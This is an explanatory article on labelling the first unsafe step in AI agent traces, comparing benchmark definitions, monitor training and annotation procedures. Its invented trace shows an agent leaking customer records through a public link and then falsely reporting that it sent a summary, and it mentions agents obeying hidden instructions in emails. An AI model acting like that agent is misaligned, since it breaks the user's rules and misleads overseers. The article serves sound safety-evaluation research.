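# Human annotation of the first unsafe step in AI agent traces

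## Agent traces and the purpose of labelling their first unsafe step

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a search engine, an email account or a command line, over many steps to carry out a request. Software records each run as a trace. Agent safety researchers read these traces to find out whether a run broke a rule or caused harm, and many now also want to identify the earliest step at which it became unsafe. Depending on the dataset, people or language models label this step. Annotators who agree that a run was unsafe often disagree about when it became unsafe, and much of this disagreement comes from different ideas about what the label means and how it will be used.

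### Agents, traces, steps and prefixes

*ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to check tool calls before they run, describes an agent's work as a loop that begins after the user makes a request. At each step, the model writes some reasoning and plans a tool call, the environment executes the call and returns a result, and the model reads that result before planning the next step. The loop ends when the task is complete.

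An agent trace, or trajectory, is the ordered record of one run. It contains the instructions, the model's thoughts, its tool calls and their results. A step is one numbered action in the trace, together with the thought before it and the result after it. Traces can be long. Those in *HINTBench*, a safety benchmark by Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), average 24 steps, compared with roughly nine and five in two earlier collections.

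A prefix is the part of a trace up to a given step, so it contains everything that could be known from the run at that moment. Prefixes matter because of monitors, also called guardrails, which read an agent's steps and can flag or block them. To block an action, a monitor has to decide before the action runs. The monitor in *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) therefore receives the task instruction, the history so far and the proposed action, but not the action's result, which does not exist yet.

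An annotator with a finished trace can read the end before judging the earlier steps. Lin and colleagues describe an agent that finds an internal file, moves it into a workspace folder and later creates a public sharing link. The first two steps look like routine office work when read in order, but like the start of a leak once the annotator knows about the link.

### One verdict for the trace, or a label for each step

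The coarsest safety label is a single verdict, safe or unsafe, on the whole run. *ATBench* (2026), a benchmark for judging agent traces, uses this label and adds categories for the source of the risk and the way the agent went wrong.

Step labels come in several forms. Mou and colleagues rate each planned tool call as safe, controversial or unsafe, given the history before it. Wang and colleagues list the risky steps in each unsafe trace and assign each step a failure type. In *JANUS* (2026), GPT-5.5 labels a trace prefix as unsafe when the events so far are sufficient evidence that the run will end in harmful execution. It uses a separate label for prefixes that carry some risk without explicit harmful intent.

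Researchers can use labels like these to find the position of the first unsafe step in a trace. Lin and colleagues, for example, take the earliest step with a hazard label in each unsafe trace. This position is more informative than a verdict on the whole trace, because it shows both that the trace was unsafe and where it first became unsafe.

Results from Wang and colleagues show how much harder it is to identify the unsafe step than to judge whether a trace is unsafe. They studied safety failures that arise without an attacker. They used a model to help plant failures in synthetic traces, and three people then accepted or rejected each trace. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 80.34 out of 100 at telling unsafe traces from safe ones. It scored 36.07 when it had to name the risky steps and the exact kind of failure at each, even though Wang and colleagues accepted any step within three of the right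 one. Part of the drop came from having to choose among twelve fine-grained failure types. With five broad categories instead, the score was 45.88, still far below 80.34.

### Training monitors

A monitor makes a decision at every step, and a verdict on the whole run does not reliably show which of those decisions were good. Suppose a monitor lets six harmless actions through and then misses a violation at the seventh. If training scores the run as a whole, the penalty for the miss falls on all seven decisions, six of which were correct. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *StepSafe* and instead score each decision at its own step. Letting an action proceed scores +1 before the risk is visible and −1 once it is. Stopping the agent gets −1 before that point and between +0.5 and +1 after it.

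The training method then samples several responses to the same prefix and subtracts from each response's score the average score of the others. A response therefore gains only by being better than the alternatives in the same situation, and later events in the run don't affect it. The language model GPT-5.6 Luna supplied the step annotations. Across five agent-safety benchmarks, the resulting monitor scored 53.0 on Youden's J, against 46.2 for the best open-source rival. Youden's J is the share of unsafe cases caught minus the share of safe cases wrongly flagged, here in percentage points. The comparison covers the whole training method, so it does not show how much of the gain came from the step labels.

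The position of the label can also shape what a monitor learns about the steps before it. Lin and colleagues train theirs to raise its estimate of risk as a hazard approaches. If the first hazard step is *h*, an earlier step *t* within a fixed distance of it has the training target

exp(−(*h* − *t* − 1)/ρ),

where ρ sets how quickly the target falls with distance. The step just before the hazard has a target of 1, and steps further back have less. An annotator who moves *h* by two positions moves the entire slope with it, and the monitor learns to react to different actions.

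Step labels are also useful in live agents. Mou and colleagues trained a monitor on about 2,200 labelled tool calls. The monitor reported problems with a call to the agent, which could then revise the call and continue the task. Harmful tool calls fell by 65% on average.

### Scoring whether a monitor acts in time

A whole-trace score credits a monitor with catching an unsafe run even if it raises the alarm only after the agent has sent a harmful email. Lin and colleagues therefore also report the share of unsafe traces in which the monitor first intervenes strictly before the first hazard step. A language model suggested their step labels, and two people independently reviewed them. On Agent Security Bench, a collection of attacks on agents, the existing monitor PolicyGuard intervened in 54.4% of unsafe traces, but did so before the first hazard step in only 8.5%.

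The second figure does not count cases where a monitor blocks the hazardous action itself before it runs, although this also prevents the harm. A monitor that halted every run at step 1 would score very well, so Lin and colleagues also report false alarms. The figure depends on where the annotators placed the hazard, because moving the label by one step can turn an early intervention into a late one.

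### Diagnosing failures

Developers want to identify the step for a different reason, which is to know what to repair. The best-known work on this concerns task failure, not safety. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) had three human experts study failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems and name the agent and the step responsible. They used a counterfactual test, under which a mistake is responsible if replacing it with a correct action, and letting the rest of the run adjust, would turn the failure into a success. If several mistakes pass the test, the earliest is chosen.

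The experts spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours on 184 annotations. Much of the difficulty came from having to check information outside the trace. For example, when an agent failed to find the information it needed on the web, the expert had to visit the same sites to see whether the information was absent or the agent had overlooked it.

A developer diagnosing a failed run can rightly use hindsight, since they already know that it failed. The right step to fix may be one whose importance became clear only ten steps later, even if no monitor could have recognised the mistake from the trace up to that step. A label made for repair can therefore be an unfair standard for judging a monitor.

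### The earliest error in mathematical reasoning

The practice of asking for the first bad step comes from research on mathematics. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) showed people a school-level problem, a reference solution and a language model's solution, and asked them to mark the first step with a major mistake. A step had a major mistake if it contained incorrect information or if the right answer could no longer be reached "without undoing that step". This method saves annotators work because one mark labels every step in the solution. Steps before the mark count as correct, and the marked step and all later ones count as incorrect. The 1,560 solutions yielded 9,856 step labels.

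Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, did the same on a far larger scale, with some 800,000 human step labels on 75,000 solutions, and also stopped at the first incorrect step. They did so partly to make a fair comparison with training on final answers alone. A wrong final answer already shows that the solution contains a mistake, so labels that end at the first mistake add only its location. They also wanted to keep the cost of labelling down, since someone who checks a solution without an answer key is in effect looking for its first mistake.

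Later work on agents tends to inherit a different reason for labelling only the first error. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *ProcessBench*, a benchmark of 3,400 solutions in which models must identify the earliest wrong step or declare the solution free of errors. Citing Lightman and colleagues, they argue that the correctness of steps after an error becomes "ambiguous or debatable". If a step finds that *x* = 2 when it should be 3, the algebra after it may follow every rule and still use the wrong number. Labelling only the earliest error avoids having to decide whether those later steps are correct.

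The task was still hard. Three experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics read each solution, and Zheng and colleagues added a fourth and a fifth where necessary until three gave the same answer. They discarded about 30% of solutions, nearly all because no three annotators agreed. The labels also showed that, among solutions with a correct final answer, 3.5% contained a wrong step in the easiest set of problems and 51.8% in the hardest. Similarly, an AI agent can break a safety rule in a run that happens to hurt nobody.

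"First error" also has no single definition, even in mathematics. *LeanPRM* (2026) trained its verifier on labels that mark the first unjustified step, whereas Zheng and colleagues count a missing justification only if it affects the validity of the solution. At three successive points in its training, the verifier flagged an earlier step than the ProcessBench label 158, 236 and 379 times. The paper attributes most of the verifier's shortfall on ProcessBench to this difference in convention, but does not test this directly. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) points out that newer reasoning models often go back and correct themselves, so an annotator who stops at the first mistake never records the correction.

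### Why the analogy weakens for agents

Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentProcessBench* that a mathematical error can often be repaired by backtracking, while a tool call may send the wrong email or delete an essential file. In their benchmark, human experts labelled 8,509 steps in 1,000 agent traces, mostly for progress on the task and only incidentally for safety. The labelling rules differ from those used for mathematical solutions in two ways. Exploratory steps get a neutral label, because an agent often has to try things to learn what its environment permits. An error also stops counting against later steps once the agent explicitly corrects it or moves on to an unrelated part of the task.

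An agent can undo some of its actions but not others, which complicates the idea of a first unsafe step. If an agent copies a confidential file into the wrong folder and deletes the copy a moment later, before anyone has opened it, a reasonable annotator might not call the copying unsafe at all. But the agent cannot take back an email that has reached a stranger. A false line in a proof is false regardless of what its author writes next or who can read it, whereas the safety of an agent's step can depend on what the agent does next and who has access to the result.

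The argument that later steps are debatable is also much weaker for agent traces. Sending customer records to an outsider is a violation whatever came before it. The debatable steps are often the early ones, when the agent has collected some data or formed a plan but has not yet affected anyone. Fan and colleagues' results are consistent with this, although they concern task errors. The best of 20 language models matched the human label on 81.6% of steps but agreed with the humans about the first error in only 65.8% of traces. Some gap is to be expected, since locating the first error exactly is a stricter test than labelling steps one at a time. Fan and colleagues suspect that an early mistake causes so many later ones that the original becomes hard to identify.

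### An invented trace

The following trace is invented, but similar elements appear in the benchmarks. Lin and colleagues describe a case involving a public link, and Wang and colleagues describe an agent that sends private notes to the wrong contact without confirming the recipient.

A user asks an agent to send Dana, an outside consultant, a summary of customer complaints. Company rules forbid sending customer records outside the company and require the agent to confirm recipients. The run goes like this:

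1. The agent searches the company drive.
2. It opens the full export of complaints, which contains names and phone numbers.
3. It decides that sending the whole file is quicker than writing a summary, and copies the file to a project folder.
4. It finds two people called Dana and picks one without checking.
5. It creates a public link to the file.
6. It drafts the email.
7. It sends the email.
8. It reports to the user that it has sent a summary.

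Annotators would agree that the trace as a whole is unsafe, because the run broke both rules. It is harder to decide which of the eight steps was the first unsafe one. By the end of step 3, the agent has stated a plan to send the full file, but nobody outside the company can open it. By the end of step 5, anyone with the link can open it, but the agent has not yet given the link to anyone.

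## Which moment counts as the first unsafe step

Two annotators may agree about everything the agent did in this run and still mark different steps as the first unsafe one. One might choose step 3, where the danger became visible, and the other step 5, where the agent exposed the file. Benchmark designers also define the step differently, depending on whether they plan to use the label to block an action, raise an alarm, rewind the agent or repair it.

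### The first action that would cause a hazard

Lin and colleagues based their definition on a monitor's choice to allow or block an action. They define the first hazard step as the earliest proposed action whose execution would cause "a concrete hazardous outcome or transition". Because the definition depends on what the action would cause, the step keeps its label even if a monitor blocks the action and no harm follows.

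They add three principles for labelling. The hazard has to be concrete, so an action that is only sensitive, controversial or unsafe-looking does not qualify. For example, opening the complaints export at step 2 of the invented trace is sensitive but does not count, because the agent has to read the complaints to summarise them. The annotator must also choose the earliest action that crosses the safety boundary on its own, given the evidence in the trace. In their file-sharing case, that action is creating the public link. If a trace does not support a reliable answer, it keeps its unsafe verdict but is left out of the timing scores. Annotators therefore don't have to invent a position, but the timing scores cover only traces with a fairly clear boundary.

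The best argument for this definition is that it matches what a monitor can do. Annotators can judge one action at a time by asking what harm would follow if it ran. The definition also avoids marking ordinary work as unsafe. An agent in a personnel department handles confidential data all day, so labeling anything that looks risky would flag nearly every run.

The word "transition" is still ambiguous. A public link changes who can read a file, even if nobody has opened it yet. Lin and colleagues treat the link in their example as an exposure of confidential data, which suggests step 5 for the invented trace, but an annotator with only the definition could reasonably choose step 7. Hindsight is also a problem, because the paper's reviewers locate the step partly from what happened after the action. If a script with a harmless name turns out to delete a database, the reviewer sees the deletion,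 while the monitor had only the name. The label is then on the right action, but matching it requires a judgment that nobody could have made from the prefix.

### Signal, boundary and last preventable step

Gu and colleagues separate the moment when danger shows from the moment when the agent breaks a rule. They argue that stepping in is often justified before the violation, once the risk is visible, and is useful only until the harm occurs. Each unsafe trace therefore gets three labels. The signal step *s* is the first step at which the risk is observable from the prefix. The boundary step *b* is the step whose execution violates the policy. The last preventable step *h* is the latest step at which intervening still prevents the harm. They require

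*s* ≤ *b* ≤ *h*,

and they count intervention as justified at every step from *s* to *h*.

With three labels, annotators don't have to use a single step to mark both the first warning and the confirmed violation. An annotator who thinks the danger was clear at step 3 and one who thinks the violation happened at step 5 can record the same three step numbers, and a monitor that intervenes at step 3 has not made an error by acting before the violation.

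GPT-5.6 Luna assigned the labels, so its instructions matter as much as the definitions in the paper's main text, and the two differ on all three points.

According to the prompt, the signal must be an action by the agent that shows concrete intent or preparation for the later violation. A risky user request or a malicious web page does not count. Suppose an agent reads an email with hidden instructions to forward the user's files. Under the main text, the risk is observable as soon as the email is in the trace, but under the prompt, the signal comes only when the agent starts to act on the instructions, which may be several steps later.

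The boundary in the prompt is wider and covers an action that "executes, attempts, materially enables, communicates, or commits to" the harmful behaviour. The agent's decision at step 3 to send the whole file could count as a commitment, although carrying out step 3 breaks no company rule. But the prompt also includes instructions to be conservative about early boundaries and not to treat harmless information gathering as a violation just because something unsafe came later.

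The third landmark changes most. The prompt calls it the harm step and describes it as the earliest action that irreversibly changes something outside the agent, delivers harmful content or otherwise brings the harm about. Often this is the same step as the last preventable one, because a monitor that acts before execution has its last chance at the very action that would do the damage. But the two can separate:

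- An agent emails customer records to ten strangers, one at a time. The harm begins with the first email, but stopping the agent at the tenth still protects one customer's data.
- An agent schedules an email for the next morning. The scheduling is the harmful action, but someone can cancel the email at any point in the night.
- An agent tries to delete a backup and the system refuses. The prompt counts a failed attempt at an irreversible operation, so the trace has a harm step with no harm to prevent.

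Since the labels came from the prompt, the safer reading of *h* is "the first action that does the harm, or tries to".

The required order, *s* ≤ *b*, also excludes dangers that first show in the result of an action. If a tool for synchronising contacts secretly uploads them, the prefix before the call contains no warning. The signal comes after the boundary, but the rule requires the annotator to put it at the boundary or earlier.

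### Failures from which the agent does not recover

Developers who want to repair an agent have a different problem, which is that many of its mistakes turn out not to matter. In *AGENTRX*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) had people annotate 170 runs that were failures to complete a task, not safety violations. The annotators marked every point where the agent did not make progress towards a correct outcome as a failure. They then chose the critical failure, which was the earliest in the causal chain from which the agent did not recover.

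The condition about recovery matters because an agent on the open web frequently hits dead ends, and the first one often has little to do with how the run ended. In 44 runs of Magentic-One, a multi-agent system for web and file tasks, the annotators found 295 failures, nearly seven per run.

One run appears both in this benchmark and in the earlier dataset by Zhang and colleagues, but with different labels. The system had to extract information from online documents. Zhang and colleagues marked step 3, where the browsing agent could not reliably open the documents. Barke and colleagues marked step 33. By then the coordinating agent had noticed the trouble and handed the job to a file-handling agent, which saved a PDF in one place and tried to read it from a path that did not exist. Both faults are real, and the label a developer had would decide whether they worked on the browser or the file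 paths.

The critical failure step is the better guide to why a run failed, but it depends entirely on how the run ends. A run that stops at a step limit never recovers from its last mistakes, however small, and nobody can tell from the first three steps whether the system will later find a way around a problem.

*OpenClawBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) covers anomalies in how agents carry out tool-use tasks. Some bear on safety, such as writing to an outside system before checking anything, and others are only careless, such as giving a confident answer on thin evidence. A language model supplied the onset labels. The guideline places the onset at the "earliest recoverable step where intervention could plausibly prevent the downstream anomaly", so that a supervisor can return the agent to just before that step, discarding the spoiled work and keeping the good work. If a tool call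 fails because the agent adopted an unsupported assumption several steps earlier, the onset is the step where the agent adopted the assumption.

Taken literally, the wording would almost always select step 1, because stopping an agent there prevents almost anything it would have done later. The definition works only if something has already gone wrong at the chosen step. Liu and colleagues add that condition elsewhere in the guideline, where they define the onset as the earliest step at which the anomaly becomes "defensible", meaning that the evidence supports calling it an anomaly. In their description of the released data, however, they define the onset as "the earliest harmful step". In the invented trace, the onset would probably be step 3, when the bad plan appears, under both phrasings in the guideline, but step 5 or 7 under the description of the data.

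### The mistake whose correction would have saved the run

The counterfactual test that Zhang and colleagues use for failed tasks can be written as a formula. Let τ be the recorded run, and let *Z*(τ) be 1 if the run failed and 0 if it succeeded. If agent *i* made a mistake at step *t*, let τ(*i*, *t*) be the run with that mistake corrected and the later steps adjusted. The mistake is decisive, written Δ(*i*, *t*) = 1, when

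*Z*(τ) = 1 and *Z*(τ(*i*, *t*)) = 0.

The label is the earliest such step:

label = min { *t* : Δ(*i*, *t*) = 1 for some agent *i* }.

This test is attractive because it ties the label to the result, excluding clumsy steps that made no difference. It also separates causing a failure from failing to recover. In the run with the unreadable documents, if the browsing agent had opened them at step 3, there would have been no reason to call the file-handling agent, and that agent's bad path might never have arisen. Step 3 can therefore pass the counterfactual test even though the system had found a way around it.

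Whether a mistake counts as decisive depends on how the later steps change once it is corrected. Zhang and colleagues have them change "to ensure correctness". Suppose a coding agent makes a slip at step 2 and an unrelated, fatal error at step 20. If correcting step 2 also makes every later step correct, the run succeeds and the slip is decisive. On that reading, nearly any mistake is decisive, so the rule picks the first one in the run. If the agent instead carries on as it normally would, step 20 still goes wrong and the slip is not decisive. An annotator could have either reading in mind, since the formula alone does not specify one.

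Annotators also predict the effect of a correction instead of carrying it out. The formula describes an experiment, but the experts used the logs and outside sources to judge how a corrected run would have gone. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) object that such a label is a hindsight judgment about a text. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, they restart coding agents partway through failed runs to measure where success becomes nearly impossible.

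The written guideline also differs from the formula. Annotators first choose the responsible agent, preferring the one with the most serious mistake if several made one, and then choose a step by that agent. Suppose a planning agent makes a modest but decisive error at step 2 and a browsing agent makes a much more serious one at step 9. The formula picks step 2, but an annotator who follows the guideline would probably pick step 9.

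### Decisive steps and unsafe steps

A step can ruin a task without endangering anyone. Barke and colleagues attributed 34.1% of the critical failures in the Magentic-One runs to an agent misreading a tool's output, which most people would call a mistake and not a hazard. Another 20.5% occurred because a safety policy or an access restriction, such as a login page, blocked the agent. In some of those runs, a safeguard may have been working as intended at the step that ended the task.

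An agent can also pass the task check despite a flawed process. Liu and colleagues report anomalies in 2,904 of 31,135 passing runs, or 9.33%. This is not a rate of safety violations, because a model assigned the labels and the anomalies include weakly supported answers that harm nobody. The decisive-error formula identifies no step in such runs. If the agent in the invented trace happened to pick the right Dana, she would receive the complaints and the task would count as a success, with *Z*(τ) = 0, even though customer records had left the company.

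One way to adapt the formula is to let *Z* = 1 mean that harm occurred. A decisive error is then the earliest mistake whose correction would have prevented the harm. This definition is reasonable, but it gives no way to tell which steps were mistakes. The agent could not have leaked the export without opening it at step 2, but opening it was a proper part of the job. The annotator needs a separate standard for what the agent should have done, which has to come from the rules the agent works under.

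### The definitions applied to the invented trace

The table applies each definition to the run with the two Danas, assuming the email contains the public link and not the file itself. For the definitions that come from task failure, "failure" means customer records reached someone outside the company, unless the last column gives another meaning.

| Definition | Step | Reason | What would change the answer |
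|---|---|---|---|
| Signal step | 3 | The agent states a plan to send the whole file. | An annotator who gives little weight to stated plans would wait for the public link at step 5. |
| Boundary step, for the rule on confirming recipients | 4 | The agent settles on one Dana without checking. | If the agent may confirm at any time before sending, the answer is step 7. |
| First hazard step | 5 | Anyone with the link can now open the file. | If a link that nobody has received is not yet a hazard, the answer is step 7. |
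| Boundary step, for the rule on customer records | 7 | The agent sends the records outside the company. | If publishing a link already counts as sending, the answer is step 5. If a commitment is enough, it is step 3. |
| Last preventable step | 7 | Blocking the email keeps the link from the recipient. | If someone can disable the link before the recipient opens it, the answer is a later step. |
| Critical failure step | 3 | The agent drops the summary and never returns to it. | If the agent had later written the summary after all, but sent it to the wrong Dana, the answer would be step 4. |
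| Earliest recoverable step | 3 | Rewinding to just before step 3 removes the bad plan and keeps the search. | If the onset is the earliest harmful step, the answer is step 5 or 7. |
| Decisive error | 3 | Writing a summary here would have kept the records inside. | If the failure in question is that the wrong person got the email, the answer is step 4. |

Four careful annotators could therefore each mark a different step (3, 4, 5 or 7) while agreeing on the facts. Two of these disagreements are about the company's rules rather than timing. Steps 4 and 7 can both be boundary steps because the company has two rules, so annotators need to know whether to look for the first breach of any rule or the breach that led to the leak. The choice between steps 5 and 7 depends on what "sending" means in the company's policy, which the trace doesn't show.

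Step 2 is not the first unsafe step under any of the definitions, but only because the agent had permission to read the export. If company rules had barred it from reading that file, step 2 would be the first unsafe step. In step 8, the agent falsely claims to have written a summary. Under Gu and colleagues' prompt, a closing message is unsafe only if its own content causes harm or materially helps to cause it, and harm caused by an earlier action is attributed to that action. A benchmark on honesty might label step 8 unsafe because of the false claim, but the step would still come after the leak.

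### Matching the definition to the use

The first hazard step and the boundary step are the natural choices for deciding when to block an action, because they concern the action that is about to run. A block disrupts the user's work, so it needs a reason that applies to that action. Blocking step 3 would stop the agent from copying a file inside the company, which no rule forbids. Gu and colleagues give a similar example, in which an agent handles personal data in its first two steps. A monitor that blocked those steps would prevent the agent from writing a report it was allowed to write.

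An early warning can rest on weaker evidence because it may be only a question to the user. The signal step is a suitable point for such a warning, and the scoring schedule in *StepSafe* favours a question asked between the signal and the boundary. The danger must be visible in the prefix, the part of the trace up to that point, because a monitor has access to nothing else.

Assigning responsibility is harder. The boundary step is the most defensible basis, because it identifies an act and the rule it broke. The decisive error is a weaker basis, even though it comes with the name of an agent, because the agent that could have saved a run is not always the one at fault. Zhang and colleagues tell annotators to choose a single agent even when none made an obvious mistake. That works for finding weak components across many runs, but it is an unfair way to judge a single run. The boundary step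 can also mislead when there are several agents, since one may attach the wrong file and another may send it in good faith. A step number doesn't show where the unsafe pressure came from. Gu and colleagues record that in a separate field, with options such as the user's request, a web page, a tool, another agent or the acting agent itself.

For diagnosis, the critical failure step identifies the problem the agent could not overcome, and the decisive error identifies the earliest step where a repair would have changed the result. A developer with many failed runs might want both, because fixing early slips that agents usually work around is a poor use of time, and fixing only the last obstacle leaves in place whatever took the agent off course. If the developer plans to rewind the agent and let it try again, the earliest recoverable step is the one to store.

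### Thoughts, attempts and executed actions

A step label does not show whether the thought, the action or the result was unsafe. This usually hardly matters, but it does at step 3. The agent's thought there, a decision to send the whole file, is alarming, but its action, copying the file to an internal folder, is not.

Annotators might count thoughts because they give the earliest warning. A monitor that reads the plan at step 3 has four more steps to act before the email goes out. But an agent may not act on a thought. It might consider sending the whole file, then remember the rule and write the summary instead. If the thought alone made the run unsafe, annotators would be penalizing an agent for reasoning its way to the right decision.

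Annotation practice varies with the kind of failure. Zhang and colleagues include wrong reasoning among the mistakes an annotator can mark, which makes sense for failed tasks, where one false conclusion can misdirect everything after it. In the checklist that Barke and colleagues wrote for their automated judge, an invented fact counts only if the agent relied on it to choose an action or reach the failing conclusion. Liu and colleagues tell their annotating model to prioritise actions, tool results and environment feedback over free-form thinking. For safety labels, the cleanest rule is that a thought can count as a signal but only an action can mark the boundary. The prompt in *StepSafe* comes close to this, but its boundary also includes an action that "commits to" harmful behaviour, and that phrase could cover a firmly worded plan.

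An agent's private reasoning does not excuse its actions either. Liu and colleagues describe agents that admit in their private reasoning that they could not verify a claim, then state it to the user without any caveat. An agent that tells the user about its doubt has the same knowledge but protects the user better. Liu and colleagues list this as a case their categories do not settle.

Failed attempts raise a separate problem. Suppose the company's mail server rejects the email the agent sends at step 7. The prompt from Gu and colleagues still places the harm at step 7, because the agent did everything needed to leak the records and the failure had nothing to do with its judgment. This is right for training a monitor, which should have blocked the email whether or not the server would have caught it. The words "would cause" in Lin and colleagues' definition also support choosing step 7,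 but less firmly. Their reviewers consider consequences too, and here the consequence was an error message. Someone compiling a register of actual leaks would count only executed actions and leave out the rejected email.

An attempt is also different from a proposal. When the monitor reads step 7, the email has not been sent, so the correct label is that it would leak the records, not that it has. Gu and colleagues have a second model check each label for typical errors, such as treating a proposed action as already executed or counting a refusal as a violation.

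Annotators can disagree about a completed action if the agent means to finish the work later. Liu and colleagues found agents that created a file with placeholders for missing details and then asked the user to supply those details. The agents were right to ask, but Liu and colleagues label creating the file first as a premature commitment. Under their rule, the later question does not move or remove the onset.

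## The annotation procedure, from guideline to marked step

After choosing a definition, a team has to divide the raw log into numbered steps, choose the annotators, and decide what they may see and where they should start. Each of these choices can change which step gets marked, even if the definition stays the same. Most of the detailed procedures come from research on task failure, but much of the work is the same for safety.

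### Dividing a trace into numbered steps

A raw log is a stream of messages, thoughts, commands and results, and every agent system writes it differently. The researcher has to decide how much of it makes one step. *CodeTracer* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a study of coding agents, counts each executed command as a step. Liu and colleagues group each action with the thought before it and the feedback after it. When one block of a log contains several tool calls, they split it if the log shows the order of the calls; otherwise, they keep it whole and record the ambiguity. They also leave missing fields empty instead of guessing what the agent did.

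What counts as a step can vary a lot even within one benchmark. In the failed runs that Barke and colleagues annotated, retail customer-service traces have a median of 36 steps, while traces from Flash, a system that diagnoses faults in cloud services, have a median of three. But each Flash step follows a stage in a troubleshooting guide and contains eight smaller steps on average, so marking one locates the failure much less precisely than marking a retail step. Annotating a Flash trace still took about 22 minutes, compared with 20 for a retail trace.

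Larger steps can hide disagreement between annotators. In the invented trace, the agent creates a public link at step 5 and emails it at step 7. If it had done both with a single command, an annotator who thinks the leak began with the link and one who thinks it began with the email would mark the same step. They would still disagree about the rule, and they would mark different steps in the next trace where the two actions are separate.

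Step numbering also causes errors. Zhang and colleagues told their annotators to count from 0, while Li and colleagues count from 1, so "step 5" is the sixth entry in one dataset and the fifth in the other. Anyone who mixes up the two conventions shifts every label by one. The easiest way to avoid this is to print the number beside each step and have annotators copy it.

The team also has to decide which entries get a step number. For safety labels it makes sense to number only the agent's actions and to show the user's messages and the tool results as context. If a web page with hidden instructions has its own number, some annotators will mark it as the first unsafe step, even though the agent didn't write it, and others will mark the agent's response to it. A separate field for the source of the risk, like the one in *StepSafe*, records the page's role without changing the label.

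### Choosing annotators and writing the guideline

Zhang and colleagues used three experts on AI agents as annotators. In *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 people to label failed runs by customer-service and coding agents, and trained them first on separate traces. Li and colleagues did the labelling themselves. Each took a set of tasks and read every run of those tasks, across 15 combinations of language model and agent software, with a reference solution at hand. Someone who works this way knows the task very well by the third or fourth run, but after watching ten runs fail at the same place, they may expect the eleventh to fail there too.

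Labeling safety requires knowledge of the rules that applied to the agent. For example, someone who works with the company's data policy, rather than an expert on AI agents, should decide whether publishing a link counts as sending records outside the company. The guideline therefore has to contain the safety rules in force, what the agent had permission to do, the chosen definition of the first unsafe step, and which breach to look for when there are several.

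The guideline also has to specify what counts as evidence. In a pilot study, Qi and colleagues had three computer science students mark every error in 50 failed runs. The students had to judge each step by what the agent had written, done and seen, without filling gaps from their own knowledge of the task. They could mark an error only if they cited explicit evidence, such as a broken instruction or a contradicted observation, in a written reason. Qi and colleagues did not accept reasons like "the agent seems off-track". By the same standard, "the agent was careless with data" would be too vague for a safety label, but "at step 5 the agent gave anyone with the link access to customer records" would be specific enough.

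Written reasons may also improve the judgment itself. Zhang and colleagues asked language models to reproduce the team's human labels on failed tasks. When they stopped asking for reasons, accuracy at naming the step fell by 4.4% for models that read one step at a time. People may not benefit in the same way, but written reasons at least let a colleague check the label.

Procedures also differ in how they handle doubtful steps, so the same readings of the same traces could produce different labels. Li and colleagues tell annotators to mark an ambiguous step incorrect and note the doubt. In the pilot by Qi and colleagues, a step counted as an error only if all three students marked it. The first rule tends to move the earliest marked step earlier in the trace, and the second tends to move it later. Liu and colleagues let annotators leave the onset blank when the evidence does not support a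 precise position.

These problems are hard to foresee without a trial. For *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) needed people to label the first false step in numbered solutions to physics problems. The lead author annotated nine solutions as worked examples and recorded a training video, and six people then labelled 18 more independently. The form also had fields for the solution's coherence and the type of error. Annotators gave the same coherence rating 92.2% of the time, and two error types made up about three quarters of their answers, so the team dropped both fields.

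The pilot also showed that annotators disagreed most about how to treat a solution that tries an approach and then abandons it. Yeadon and colleagues decided that this is not an error, but that a false claim made along the way is. They also gave annotators an example of a solution that misstates a height at step 2 and makes an unrelated mistake at step 7 that determines the final answer. The correct label is step 2, because they wanted the first false step, not the most damaging one. A safety guideline needs the same kind of example. If an agent opens a forbidden file at step 2 and leaks a different file at step 7, annotators told only to mark the "first unsafe step" may well disagree about which of the two to mark.

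### What annotators may see

The annotators who labelled failed tasks for Zhang, Barke, Li and Qi all knew that the runs had failed. Those working for Qi and colleagues also saw details of the failure, such as which software tests the agent's code failed. Annotators on *CodeTracer* could enter the environment where the agent had worked to check doubtful cases. This extra information suits labels made for repair better than labels made for judging a monitor, which has only the prefix.

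Yeadon and colleagues tested how hiding the later steps of a trace affects the search for its first error. They used eight language models as monitors instead of human annotators, and written physics solutions instead of agent traces. Three models, one of which was also a monitor, had produced 237 solutions to 79 difficult questions. In one condition, each monitor read a whole solution without the correct answer. In the other, it read one step at a time, with later steps hidden, and had to decide whether the current step introduced the first error. On average, the monitors identified the exact step in 26.1% of the flawed solutions when they read the whole solution and in 19.6% when later steps were hidden. They missed 38.3% of the flawed solutions in the first condition and 42.2% in the second.

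The difference can't be attributed entirely to hiding the ending. Yeadon and colleagues point out that reading step by step also splits up the solution and requires many verdicts instead of one, so the chance of a false alarm grows with the length of the trace. Still, the result suggests that a live monitor may not match labels made from complete traces.

When Yeadon and colleagues gave the monitors the correct answer, the share of flawed solutions they missed fell from 38.3% to 16.5%, but the share in which they flagged a step after the true first error rose from 20.9% to 34.7%. The monitors may have worked backward from the conclusion and stopped too soon, but the experiment doesn't establish this. If people behave similarly, annotators who know the outcome will find more of the unsafe runs but will sometimes mark a step after the first unsafe one.

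False information about the outcome had a much larger effect. Yeadon and colleagues took 50 solutions with no known error and gave seven of the monitors a different, wrong answer as the correct one. The share of solutions flagged rose by 58 percentage points. In 82.9% of the newly flagged cases, the monitor placed the error at a step inside the reasoning, not at the conclusion. False information also led monitors to miss real errors. In 177 cases, a monitor had found the exact error in a flawed solution when it had no answer to compare. When it was given the solution's wrong conclusion as the correct answer, it reported no errors in 98 of those cases.

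These results are about models, but there is a clear risk for human annotators too. Outcome checks are sometimes wrong. Yeadon and colleagues found incorrect or defective reference answers for 16 of the 99 physics questions they reviewed closely. If an automatic check wrongly flags a leak, annotators who trust it may search a harmless run until they find a step to blame. If the check misses a real violation, they may overlook it too.

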